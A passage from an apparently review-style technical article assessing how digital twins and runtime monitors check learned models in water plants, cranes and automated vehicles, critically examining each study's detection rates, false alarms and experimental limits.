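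The paper plots one run with the twin and one without, and does not state how many times the researchers repeated each. A robot that met the bump at a slightly different angle might have crossed it without the twin's help. The robot also used conventional navigation software, so the twin had no learned model to check.

The correction rule reacted to an existing speed difference rather than predicting the robot's motion, so the experiment is closer to a test of feedback control than of a twin's predictions. If a robot were stuck against a wall, the same rule would make it push harder. That situation would need the braking rule, which was not tested.

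### A twin that screens a learned agent's decisions

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin built from recordings of SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a six-stage water-treatment testbed whose recordings security researchers often use. The twin screens the decisions of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent protects the plant's control network by changing the controllers' network addresses every few minutes so that an intruder can't build a lasting map of them.

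Changing addresses can disturb the water treatment. The controllers read their inputs and update their outputs every 500 milliseconds. If a change delays or loses a message just as a valve should move, the valve stays in the wrong position until the next cycle. The same delay does little harm when the process is steady. The agent's reward depends on how unpredictable the addresses are and on lost messages, so without the twin, nothing discourages it from changing addresses when a valve is about to move.

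The twin is a neural network that uses the last 50 seconds of readings to predict the next ten. Before a new set of addresses takes effect, the software predicts how the change would affect two tank levels and the acidity of the water. The first tank's alarm limits are 500 and 800 mm. The software keeps a 30 mm guard band inside each limit and allows about 11 mm more for the twin's error, so it accepts a change only if the first tank's predicted level stays between about 541 and 759 mm. If it rejects the change, the old addresses stay in use for another interval.

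Although the paper describes its results as coming from the SWaT testbed, very little of the experiment used real equipment.

| Part of the experiment | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Twin's training data | Five days of plant records from December 2015 |
| Background network traffic | Recorded at the plant and replayed |
| Water treatment process | Simulated from the plant's documented equipment data |
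| Network and control loops | Emulated in software |
| Twin's computing time | Measured on a workstation and two small computers |

The researchers built the simulated plant from equations and trained the twin on recordings, so the two shared no parameters, which made this a better test than checking a simulator against a copy of itself. On data not used in training, the twin's typical error when predicting one second ahead was equivalent to about 4 mm in the first tank.

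The agent with a digital twin had no safety violations, defined as a reading outside its limits for two seconds in a row, in 50 simulated runs of 30 minutes each. The closest learned alternative, a similar agent without a twin, had five violations, all in acidity. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.056), and the two systems also differed in ways other than the twin.

Comparing versions of the same system is more informative. When Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues removed only the rule that blocks unsafe changes, they counted eight violations. The agent could still see a summary of the twin's predictions, but this did little to keep the plant safe, so the benefit came from the check's ability to reject decisions.

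Another test suggests that the check picked moments when the process could tolerate losing messages. The full system lets messages already in transit finish under the old addresses. Without this feature, it lost 11.3% of messages, almost twice the alternative agent's 5.9%. Even so, its tracking error, which measures how far the process strayed from its target, was only 0.055, compared with 0.920 for the alternative. With fixed addresses and no defence, the error was 0.042.

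The study does not show that the check needed a predictive twin. An address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while tank levels change over minutes, so a simple rule that blocks changes whenever a reading is already close to its limit might work just as well. The researchers acknowledge this but did not test such a rule.

Screening also slightly weakened security. The software rejected about 10% of the proposed changes, and 14.8% of an intruder's probes reached an address in use, compared with 12.4% for the alternative agent and 99.5% with fixed addresses.

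Real network equipment could be a bigger problem. The researchers allow 50 milliseconds to decide on and install a change, and the emulated system took about 22 milliseconds on average. However, they cite tests of commercial switches in which one took up to 400 milliseconds to apply a rule it had already confirmed. On such a switch, the change could take effect well after the moment for which the software had checked it. They plan tests with industrial controllers and switches, and expect the first results in early 2027.

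### A check on the twin itself

If engineers retrain a twin on the plant's records, an attacker who alters those records could corrupt it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore added a test that uses the conservation of water instead of the twin's predictions. Suppose a valve lets 2.5 m³ an hour into a tank and a pump removes 1.8 m³ an hour. The volume should grow by 0.7 m³ an hour. If the level sensor shows no change and the twin predicts none, the residual between them is zero, but the water balance is off by 0.7 m³ an hour. This exceeds the limit of 0.35, so the software raises an alarm.

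If the water balance is right but the twin suddenly disagrees with the sensors, the twin is probably wrong. A disagreement that develops over weeks counts as a maintenance problem, since equipment wear can cause it.

In simulated attacks, the researchers altered 10% of the records used for retraining. The corrupted twin let through a harmful change in 78.5% of attempts without the extra tests and in 12.1% with them. An attacker could still keep the balance correct by altering the level readings and the command records consistently.

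Wear could also cause false alarms, because the test assumes the pump's original flow rate. A pump that moved 20% less water would put the balance off by 0.36 m³ an hour, just over the limit. The researchers did not test the alarm on worn plant equipment.

To test a twin that no longer matches its plant, they altered the equipment parameters in the twin and left the simulated plant unchanged.

| Error in the twin | Tracking error | Violations in 50 runs | Share of intruder's probes flagged |
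|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0 | 94.2% |
| Pump efficiency 5% too low | 0.062 | 0 | 91.8% |
| Pump efficiency 10% too low | 0.089 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Valve friction 15% too high | 0.134 | 3 | 82.1% |
| Several errors combined | 0.178 | 5 | 78.3% |

With the combined errors, the system had as many violations as the alternative agent without a twin, although its tracking error was still much lower. The inaccurate twin also blocked more harmless changes, which weakened the network's defence. An operator who saw fewer intruder alerts might wrongly conclude that there were fewer intruders.

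The researchers suggest a trial period for any new plant. For the first 14 days, the system would only observe, and its error would have to stay below 0.1 for seven days in a row. For the next 14 days, it would make changes half as often, with a guard band twice as wide, and go back to fixed addresses after any violation. The limit of 0.1 may be too high. If it uses the same scale as the table, a twin with a 10% error in pump efficiency would pass, even though that twin allowed a violation.

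### Disagreement as a sign of an attack

A twin can also check the plant's sensor readings. Here the twin is the learned model, and a large residual may mean that somebody is attacking the plant. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, tested this on recordings from SWaT and from HAI, an industrial control dataset with labelled attacks, and on simulated data from BATADAL, a benchmark based on a water distribution system.

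The researchers trained a neural network on normal operation and used it to predict the sensor readings one, three, five and ten steps ahead. Their software measures the size of the prediction errors, how long they last and how fast they grow as the predictions reach further ahead. It scores how unusual this combination is and adds up the scores with a cumulative-sum test. The researchers then repeated the tests with a degraded twin, whose data arrived ten readings late and could have gaps.

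| Dataset | Twin's data | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Average delay (readings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Normal | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 22 |
| SWaT | Degraded | 35 of 35 | 1.65% | 26 |
| HAI | Normal | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 28 |
| HAI | Degraded | 49 of 50 | 1.67% | 44 |
| BATADAL | Normal | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 10 |
| BATADAL | Degraded | 4 of 5 | 1.67% | 12 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 98% detection reliability" on SWaT is the share of attacks detected, which was 100%, multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate.

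With this detector's settings, a false-alarm rate below 2% can still mean frequent false alarms. Each alarm lasts for ten readings, and the software then ignores new alarms for another 50, so it can start at most one alarm every 60 readings, a rate of 1.67%. The detector reached exactly that rate on HAI and BATADAL with the degraded twin, and came close on SWaT, at 1.38%. If the rate counts new alarms per reading, as the paper's definition suggests, the detector was raising false alarms almost as often as it could. At one reading a second, the SWaT rate would mean about 50 false alarms an hour.

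This weakens the detection results too, because an attack counts as detected if any alarm starts while it is under way. A timer that raised an alarm every 60 readings would be credited with detecting every attack longer than 60 readings.

The cumulative-sum settings probably explain the frequent alarms. The software subtracts only 0.05 from each standardised score and raises an alarm when the sum passes 3. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, noise alone would push the sum past 3 about every ten readings. Adding the 60-reading wait gives about one false alarm per 70 readings, or 1.4%, close to the figure for SWaT.

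The HAI result with normal data is the most convincing. The detector responded to an attack after 28 readings on average, much sooner than chance would explain, given that false alarms came about once every 208 readings. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that degrading the twin can make some attacks easier to see, because detections on BATADAL rose from two to four. But false alarms also more than tripled, so the two extra detections may have been luck.

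### Detecting drift on a model crane

Mertens and Denil tested whether their error measures could detect drift on a real machine, a gantry crane about one-tenth the size of a port crane. Motors move a cart along a beam and hoist a container 5 cm long. The controller uses the twin's equations to plan a path that leaves the container hanging almost still when it arrives. Sensors record the cart's position and speed and the angle of the rope.

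The researchers first ran the crane normally along ten paths and set each alarm threshold at the highest error they saw. To imitate worn bearings, which would slow the cart, they tried tightening the screws on the cart but could not reliably return them to their original position. Instead, they left the crane unchanged and raised the maximum speed in the twin, normally 0.281 m/s, by between 2% and 20%. They did ten runs at each of five settings.

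The table shows the smallest speed error that each measure detected.

| Measure | Cart position | Cart speed | Rope angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Distance scaled by uncertainty, simple average | 10% | 10% | About 20% |
| Distance scaled by uncertainty, root-mean-square | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Unreliable |
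| Maximum relative error | Unreliable | Larger errors only | Larger errors only |

Mertens and Denil had earlier simulated a crane whose rope was up to 10% too long or too short, and every measure responded to the error. On the real crane, with a different fault and noisier data, some measures barely worked, so choosing a measure from the simulation would have been misleading. Engineers should therefore test a measure on the actual machine, with the faults they expect, before using it.

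In the experiment, raising the twin's maximum speed changed the controller's planned path as well as the fault, and the new path might need a different threshold. The researchers suspect this explains some of the poor results. It could also have caused some of the alarms that appear correct.

The false alarm rate is also unknown, because the researchers used all ten normal runs to set the thresholds. If normal runs vary randomly, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the highest of the previous ten. For a crane that makes 30 trips an hour, that would be almost three false alarms an hour from each measure. Mertens and Denil suggest combining several measures by majority vote, which could reduce false alarms if the measures do not all react to the same noise.

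After detecting the mismatch, they tried to repair the twin by searching for the maximum speed that best fitted the recorded motion. The crane's true maximum was 0.282 m/s. When the search started from the speed in the planned path, it gave 0.294 m/s on average, about 4% too high. The paper gives this error as 2.4%, which does not match its figures. When the search started from 90% of the planned speed, it gave 0.279 m/s on average, about 1% too low.

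The individual results varied more than these averages suggest. With the first starting point, their standard deviation was 0.024 m/s, or about 9% of the true value. A single repair could therefore leave the twin with a larger error than the 2% or 5% fault that prompted it. The better starting point reduced the standard deviation to 0.01 m/s, but it relied on somebody noticing that the cart was slower than planned.

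### Finding the part that is wrong

In the crane experiment, the researchers knew which parameter they had changed. In a larger system, engineers have to find the faulty part before they can repair the twin. In *A Model-Based Approach for Monitoring and Diagnosing Digital Twin Discrepancies*, Hosseinkhani, Leucker and colleagues (2024) propose a way to find that part using only a list of the system's parts and their connections. The method works even if some of the twin's parts are neural networks whose calculations are hard to trace.

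One example is a tent with three heated zones and four temperature sensors at the edges and between the zones. The digital twin simulates how heat spreads through the tent. It also switches the heaters on and off to keep each zone above 20°C. Software raises an alarm if a sensor's reading stays well below that temperature or rises too slowly.

The diagnosis assumes that a working part with correct inputs produces a correct output, so a wrong output means that the part or something feeding it is faulty. Suppose the two sensors on either side of the first zone stay cold while the other two warm up normally. A broken first heater would explain both cold readings. Two broken sensors would also explain them, but that would require two faults. The method looks for explanations with as few faults as possible, so the heater would be the main suspect.

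The result depends on what the engineers put on the list. If somebody had left a tent flap open and the list didn't include flaps, the method would attribute the fault to the heater or its controller. The alarm rules also need care. One example in the paper requires the temperature to rise by 5% within 42 seconds, which is 0.9 degrees for a tent at 18°C but only 0.1 degrees at 2°C, when the occupants need heat most.

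The heating controllers also compare their own simulations with the measured temperatures. If only the simulation is wrong, the software can start updating it without sending anyone to inspect the heater. Hosseinkhani and colleagues designed the example to explain the reasoning, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would find the right part in a large plant.

### Testing an update before using it

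Repairing a twin can make it worse, as the variation in the crane results shows. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides when to update a twin, updates it, and tests the new version before using it. They tried it on directed energy deposition, a way of building metal parts by melting material as the machine adds it. They used a physics simulation in place of the machine, and the twin was a neural network that predicted the process and a range of uncertainty. The controller used these predictions to choose its next actions.

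To detect drift, the software calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on each new reading. While the network still matches the process, these adjustments point in different directions and roughly cancel out. When the process changes, they start to point the same way. Tracking them can reveal changes that a single average error would not show, especially when a network predicts several quantities. To save computing time, the software tracks the adjustments for only one layer of the network.

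The update keeps the network's original weights fixed and fits a small number of extra ones to the new data. This makes limited data less likely to erase what the network had already learned.

The software then compares the old and new versions on the same recent readings. Because errors often come in runs, it resamples blocks of neighbouring readings instead of treating each reading as independent. The new version replaces the old one only if its improvement is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

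Chen and colleagues gradually changed the material's properties in the simulation. Their system followed the intended process more closely and broke fewer limits than the alternatives they tried, and the updated network predicted more accurately. The study did not use a physical machine, so it did not test the method against faulty sensors or disturbances missing from the simulation.

The method assumes that the process stays fairly stable for a while after each update. If the process keeps changing quickly, new versions of the model may repeatedly fail the test, leaving the old one in use. The researchers describe this as a loss of responsiveness, since no untested model takes over. But the old version no longer matches the process, so a safety check would still need a fallback.

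### Planted faults and a learned model's own errors

These experiments test different parts of the problem, but none combines a physical machine, a learned model that makes its own mistakes, and a separate twin kept up to date with that machine.

| Study | What was tested | Source of the errors | Physical machine running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betzer and colleagues | Speed commands from conventional software | Bumps under a mat | Yes |
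| Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues | Network changes chosen by a learned agent | The agent's own decisions | No |
| Kampourakis and colleagues | Sensor readings | Staged or simulated attacks | No, recorded and simulated data |
| Mertens and Denil | The twin's match to a crane | A wrong speed limit in the twin | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Updates to a learned twin | Changed material properties | No |

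Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues came closest, because the agent's bad decisions were its own and the twin was built from different data than the simulated plant. But the simulation contained only the disturbances the researchers had included, and the agent chose network addresses instead of controlling the water directly. The sideways-speed network described in the first section made its own errors in real vehicles, but the filter beside it still used another car's parameters.

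Planted faults are probably easier to catch than a learned model's own errors. An experimenter usually puts the fault in one place, such as a single sensor, and leaves the twin working normally, but a learned model may fail in conditions that are also outside the twin's validity domain. Suppose a twin catches 98% of planted faults on a rig. If a quarter of the model's own errors happen outside the twin's validity domain, and the twin catches only 40% of those and 98% of the rest, it catches about 84% of the model's errors overall.

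Rigs are still the best place to answer some questions because researchers can plant faults, measure the true values, and run the same test with and without the check, as they did with the water plant. That comparison would be hard to justify on a public road.

Short experiments are much less useful for studying rare errors and slow wear. The 50 simulated runs of the water plant add up to 25 hours of operation. A learned model that makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours would probably make none in that time, and a pump would hardly wear.

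## Vehicle simulations and recorded traffic

Engineers can include every pump, valve and pipe that affects a water tank in its digital twin, but they cannot list in advance everything a car might encounter, which could include a cyclist, a fallen branch or a mattress. Checking what the car has detected therefore also requires a model of the surrounding traffic, which is much harder to trust than a model of the car.

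### The car and its surroundings

A twin of the car models its motion, tyres, brakes and battery. Known physics relates these to readings from instruments that carmakers already fit. If the brakes apply 6,000 N to a 1,500 kg car, it decelerates at 4 m/s² regardless of what its cameras detect. The model still needs good parameters. Kalyanasundaram and colleagues point out that detailed vehicle models depend heavily on the tyre model and on tyre wear, but a twin can track the wear.

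A twin of a car's surroundings relies on perception, usually a neural network, for all its information about a lorry ahead, because the lorry doesn't send its speed or mass to the car. Giving the twin its own radar or lidar keeps it separate from the network it checks, but software still has to decide which reflections belong to the same object, and that software is often machine-learned too.

Physics also predicts the car's own position one second ahead much more accurately than the position of a pedestrian who might step off the kerb.

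Large-scale digital twins of traffic exist. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) mentions a continuously synchronised twin of the Geneva motorway. To check a car's perception, however, a twin has to represent the positions of individual road users to within about a metre.

### A shared picture from roadside sensors

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020), an early attempt, simulated a network of roadside sensors. Each sensor tracks passing objects and sends a list of them to a central computer, which groups reports that seem to describe the same object and merges them into one picture of the traffic. The researchers, then at Intel Labs, based the faults they tested on experience with real roadside sensors in Germany, but ran all the tests in simulation.

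The software first checks whether each object is within the sensor's field of view and whether another object should be hiding it. It then compares the object's position with a road map and its size and speed with physical limits, such as a maximum length of 25 m. An object less than 2 m long and wide that moves faster than 20 m/s is implausible, because it is the size of a pedestrian or cyclist but much too fast to be one. Finally, the software compares the sensors with one another.

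The results go into a calculation from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that keeps "probably not there" separate from "don't know". Each sensor divides a total of 1 among three possibilities:

exists = *t* *q*, does not exist = *t*(1 − *q*), unknown = 1 − *t*

Here *t* is the trust the software assigns to the sensor for that spot, based on the sensor's general reliability and its view of the spot, and *q* is how plausible the reported object is.

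Suppose radar A has a clear view and a reliability of 0.9, so *t* is 0.9. It reports a car with a well-established track, which scores 0.99, but the car is 0.75 m outside the mapped road, which scores 0.81. Multiplying the scores gives a *q* of 0.80. The shares are 0.72 for "exists", 0.18 for "does not exist" and 0.10 for "unknown".

Radar B, equally reliable, also has a clear view of that spot but reports nothing. Its shares are 0 for "exists", 0.9 for "does not exist" and 0.1 for "unknown". The software multiplies each of A's shares by each of B's. A combination of "exists" and "unknown" counts as "exists", which gives 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072. In the same way, "does not exist" gets 0.27 and "unknown" gets 0.01. The software discards the remaining 0.648, where the radars contradict each other, and divides the other three results by their sum of 0.352. The new shares are 0.20, 0.77 and 0.03. The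 existence probability is the "exists" share plus half of the "unknown" share, or 0.22.

| What radar B does | Probability that the car exists |
|---|---|
| Reports the same car, with the same scores | 0.90 |
| Cannot see the spot because a lorry is in the way | 0.77 |
| Has a clear view but reports nothing | 0.22 |

Without the occlusion check, the software would count B's failure to detect a real car hidden behind the lorry as evidence that the car isn't there. The calculation also treats the two radars as independent, so a common-cause failure could make a car that isn't there look almost certain.

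Geissler and colleagues averaged the results over five-second intervals because a single low probability doesn't identify a broken sensor. They also counted how often each sensor missed an object it should have detected, and how often it reported one it should not have been able to detect. They diagnosed a fault when an average differed from normal by more than the statistical uncertainty.

The first two faults in the table affected one of 12 radars along a simulated motorway. The third affected one of two lidars at a simulated city junction, where a neural network detected the objects.

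| Fault | Missed objects | Unexpected objects | Existence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar turned by a few degrees | More for the faulty radar | Fewer for the faulty radar | Lower nearby |
| Radar accepts tracks on too little evidence | More for its neighbours | No clear change | Lower nearby |
| Mud covers part of a lidar | More for the dirty lidar | Not part of the reported trace | Lower in the middle of the junction |

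The second fault could easily mislead a technician. The faulty radar reported objects that did not exist, so its healthy neighbours appeared to miss them. A technician who looked only at missed objects would inspect the wrong radars.

The method assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time. It also checks each sensor against a picture built from every sensor's reports, including its own, which matters less with 12 overlapping radars than with two lidars. The paper shows that the three faults leave different traces, but does not measure how often ordinary traffic would produce similar traces.

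*Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a similar picture from both connected cars and roadside sensors, then using it to judge each car's perception as it drives. The paper lists design questions that remain open. A car also needs a check that works on roads without such a network.

### Testing reported motion against physics

A check aboard the car can at least test whether objects move in physically possible ways. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, also from Intel Labs, combines a motion check with a lidar check. The motion check predicts each object's next position from its reported speed, heading, acceleration and turn rate, and compares that prediction with the next report. The lidar check divides the area around the car into a grid and marks the cells that contain an obstacle.

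The researchers tested the checks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They started with the simulator's exact list of objects and added errors to it. They wanted to catch position errors of 1 m, which can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and speed errors of 3 m/s. The table shows roughly how large an error had to be for reliable detection.

| Error | Lidar check | Motion check |
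|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | 0.7 m, or 0.4 m with a finer grid | Not detected |
| Brief position error | About the same | 0.4 m |
| Constant speed error | Not detected | 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | Not detected | 2 m/s |

A brief speed error is easy to catch because it implies an impossible acceleration. The check allows for an acceleration of 7 m/s², or a change of 0.7 m/s over a tenth of a second, plus about 1.4 m/s for measurement error, so a jump of more than about 2.1 m/s raises an alarm. A constant speed error is harder to catch because it causes no jump. If the network always overstates a pedestrian's speed by 3 m/s, the predicted position is only 0.3 m off after a tenth of a second, which is about as much measurement error as the check has to allow. Comparing positions over a longer interval would help, as would radar, which can directly measure an object's speed towards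 or away from the car.

On recorded lidar data from real streets, the lidar check caught about 90% of the larger position errors. Most of the errors it missed involved objects that were partly or fully hidden from the lidar. The position errors were again planted, this time in the recordings' hand-labelled objects, and did not come from a network.

The paper describes the motion check's false-alarm rate, below 0.5%, as negligible. If that rate applies to each object at each update, a car that tracks 30 objects ten times a second could have up to 1.5 false alarms a second. That would be far too many for emergency braking, though a planner might still work if each alarm only made it treat one object more cautiously.

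*Safe Perception* (2022) describes a lidar monitor for objects that the network has missed. The monitor detects only whether obstacles are present, ignoring their exact size. The researchers assume that the lidar receives reflections from every relevant object that isn't hidden, and they examined this assumption on recorded data from Lyft.

### Two networks that disagree

Another approach compares the outputs of two learned models. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidars. One neural network detects objects in the camera images and another detects them in the lidar data. Software compares the two networks' results for each object's class, distance and size, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much.

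The reference in this comparison is a second learned model, not a digital twin. Neither network uses a model of the car or the traffic to predict what the other should detect. The closest thing to a twin is the "safe zone", an area around the car that the software calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. The comparison covers only objects inside that zone, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not stop the vehicle.

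In a car park test, the researchers attached a poster of a car to a box in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network found only a few scattered points and assigned no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the software triggered an emergency stop.

Stopping was reasonable because there was a box in the road. But the comparison could not show which network was right, since two networks that disagree have no majority. If both had missed the box, they would not have disagreed and there would have been no alarm.

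In another scene, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. A separate anomaly detector, which looks for images unlike the training data, flagged the person's posture and triggered a stop. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. When they repeated the test, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian and the anomaly detector did not flag the scene. This shows that the retraining worked for this scene, but not that it would work for a different person in a different street.

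Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and give no detection or false-alarm rates. They tested each monitor separately and did not test the planned switch to a simpler, non-learned perception system. They intend to measure performance on public roads next.

### Physical models running beside learned estimators

Online checking should be easier when the learned model estimates something about the car itself. Recent studies run a learned estimator alongside a physical model, but they mostly use the physical model for purposes other than checking the estimator.

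Kalyanasundaram and colleagues combine their sideslip network with two simple motion models. The first uses only geometry, which works at low speed, when the tyres hardly slip. For example, if the car's centre of gravity is halfway between the axles and the front wheels are turned by 10 degrees, it calculates a sideslip angle of about 5 degrees. The second model makes a rough estimate from the differences between wheel speeds and refines it with a Kalman filter, which makes it better at high speed.

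When the network's stated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the simplest version of the software mixes in the motion model that suits the current speed:

*β* = *δ* *β*ₘ + (1 − *δ*) *β*ₙ

*β*ₘ is the motion model's estimate, *β*ₙ is the network's, and *δ* is the network's uncertainty. If the estimates are 5 and 2 degrees and *δ* is 0.6, the result is 3.8 degrees. (The published formula for *δ* makes 1 its minimum, but the mixing rule makes sense only if 1 is the maximum.)

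Mixing the estimates can improve average accuracy, but it is a weak check. If the network is wrong but its uncertainty is below the threshold, the software uses its estimate unchanged, however far it is from the motion model's. Another version trains an extra network to combine the estimates, which makes it even harder to show that the physical model acts independently. Since both estimates are already available, the software could also calculate the scaled residual between them and raise an alarm when it is large, with almost no extra computation.

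Schäfke and colleagues also ran a physical filter alongside a learned estimator in 2026, but only to compare the accuracy of the two. Neither study updated the vehicle's mass or tyre parameters during the drive, so neither physical model was a full digital twin.

*Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024) designs a monitor for a neural network that steers a car towards the centre of its lane. The monitor includes an observer, which estimates the system's state from its measurements. The example uses a simplified car with a fixed mass of 1,573 kg, so passengers and luggage would introduce an error that a twin could correct. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) analyses whether a control loop remains stable when a neural network replaces one of its sensors. Proving stability is useful, but a stable loop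 can still settle at the wrong value.

A battery is a promising case for a twin because charge is easy to account for. Suppose a 200 Ah battery starts at 60% and supplies 100 A for six minutes. It loses 10 Ah, so the twin predicts 55%. If a learned estimator outputs 48%, the residual is seven percentage points. The twin needs regular correction, because a constant 1 A error in the current sensor would shift its prediction by five points in ten hours. It also has to track ageing, since 10 Ah is more than 6% of the capacity of a battery that has faded to 160 Ah.

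*Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* lists battery management as one use of vehicle twins, specifically diagnosing and predicting the condition of batteries and charging systems. Using a twin to check a machine-learning estimate during a drive would be a different use and would require separate measurements of missed errors and false alarms.

### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

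Those measurements could also become outdated when engineers retrain the network, even if the check stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in CARLA in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages. A fixed monitor with its own lidar ran alongside the network and used conventional calculations to detect obstacles and brake.

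Each of the five versions drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed every crash with the monitor on, letting it brake only in the last two seconds. This limit made the comparison fair, because earlier braking would have changed the drive and the car might never have met the same hazard.

The table compares the fifth version, which was the safest without the monitor, with the second version, which was the safest with it on.

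| Traffic | Measure | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Normal | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
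| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, further training reduced the controller's own crashes by 26% but increased crashes of the complete car by 18%. The monitor still reduced crashes for every version of the controller, but it did so less after the further training.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an early controller would cause 80 crashes of a kind the monitor prevents 90% of the time and 20 of a kind it prevents 20% of the time. The monitor prevents 76 of the 100, leaving 24. Training then cuts the first kind to 20 but raises the second to 30. The controller would now cause only 50 crashes, but the monitor prevents 24 of them, leaving 26.

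If training had removed easy crashes without adding hard ones, the monitor's success rate would have fallen even though the car had become safer. The complete car gets worse only if training creates more of the mistakes that the monitor misses. A falling success rate is therefore a good reason to investigate an update, but it doesn't prove that the update is dangerous.

Engineers cannot measure a monitor's success rate once and keep using it. If Terrosi and colleagues had applied the second version's rate to the fifth version, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174. The same applies to a digital twin with a fixed alarm threshold. A retrained network may make fewer errors overall, but more of them may leave no residual. Engineers need to test the network and the twin together after every update to either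 one.

The simulated car drove very badly by normal standards, so the researchers had many crashes to count. They present the result as proof that the effect is possible and make no claim about how common it is in real cars. The experiment could not have shown how common it is, because it used only five saved versions from one training process.

The monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, or about two to six a minute at ten steps a second. The software ignored alerts until the last two seconds before a crash, so false alarms could not cause accidents. The crash rates with the monitor are therefore probably too low.

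### Twins for testing before release

Most published "digital twins" of automated cars are for testing, not for checking a car while it drives. Awaad, Elged and colleagues presented one in *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation* at DVCon, a conference on electronic design. It simulates a car that has no physical counterpart, connecting CARLA to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and adding a monitor that checks following distance, speed and collisions.

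In the first of five scenarios, the simulated car followed another for 135 seconds without breaking a rule. The researchers then changed Apollo's code to read every speed limit as double its real value, and the monitor recorded 227 violations in 120 seconds. Other changes made the car follow too closely and eventually hit the one in front. Each of the last two scenarios had only one collision, but the monitor logged a new violation at every step until the car had travelled far enough, so the violation count is a poor measure of the number of crashes.

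Testing the monitor in simulation is a useful way to find programming errors, but it gives the monitor an advantage it would not have on the road. The monitor calculates a safe following distance from both cars' speeds, which the simulator supplies exactly. A real car has to estimate the other car's speed from sensor data.

The calculation also assumes a response time of 0.01 seconds, which gives a safe distance of about 9 m when both cars are travelling at 30 km/h. A response time of 0.5 seconds would raise that distance to about 22 m, so a check tuned in this simulation could approve a dangerous gap for a real system that responds more slowly.

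Other testing twins model a specific vehicle in more detail. *Digital Twins in the Cloud* (2025) models the engine, gearbox, steering and sensors of OpenCAV, a research car. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) does the same for an off-road vehicle in a virtual forest. Engineers could start from models like these to build an online twin, but they would have to add synchronisation with the car, a time limit on each calculation, and a rule for what happens when the twin is wrong.

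*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) connects a physical vehicle to a simulation. The simulation's original equations of motion did not match the vehicle precisely, and network delays made the time between readings uncertain, so the researchers trained a recurrent neural network to predict the motion instead. That may make tests more realistic, but a learned twin used as an online check could share the errors of the model it checks.

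### What simulated traffic leaves out

A simulator contains only the effects that somebody has added. Geissler and colleagues knew from real motorway tests that radars sometimes detect vehicles beyond their normal range, so they added these detections to their simulation. Their simulated traffic was also simpler than real traffic. Cars did not overtake, and at the junction only one road had a green light at a time.

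Recorded traffic contains real sensor noise and behaviour, but it cannot change in response to the check. Researchers can use it to measure whether an alarm was correct, but not whether braking would have prevented or caused a crash.

Neither method can show how often rare, dangerous errors occur on real roads. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take more than 6.62 billion km of testing. A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need about 75 years to cover that distance. The results of Terrosi and colleagues suggest that if engineers updated the network during that time, kilometres driven with the old version could not simply count towards validating the new one.

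## What is known from systems in service and from practitioners

Published field cases so far contain very little evidence on how often a twin's check is wrong. Service records should be the best source, because machines run for far more hours in service than in any test programme. Engineers use twins to find machine faults, plan maintenance and decide which products to test, but none of the twins in the cases below checks a learned model's safety-critical output while a machine is running.

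Some of these cases involve real equipment, with residuals and alarm thresholds like those of a safety check. Some are more trustworthy than others, because a university team has less to gain from a good result than a manufacturer that helped write the study. An interview with a company's own engineer is weaker evidence than either kind of study.

### Early warnings from a wind turbine

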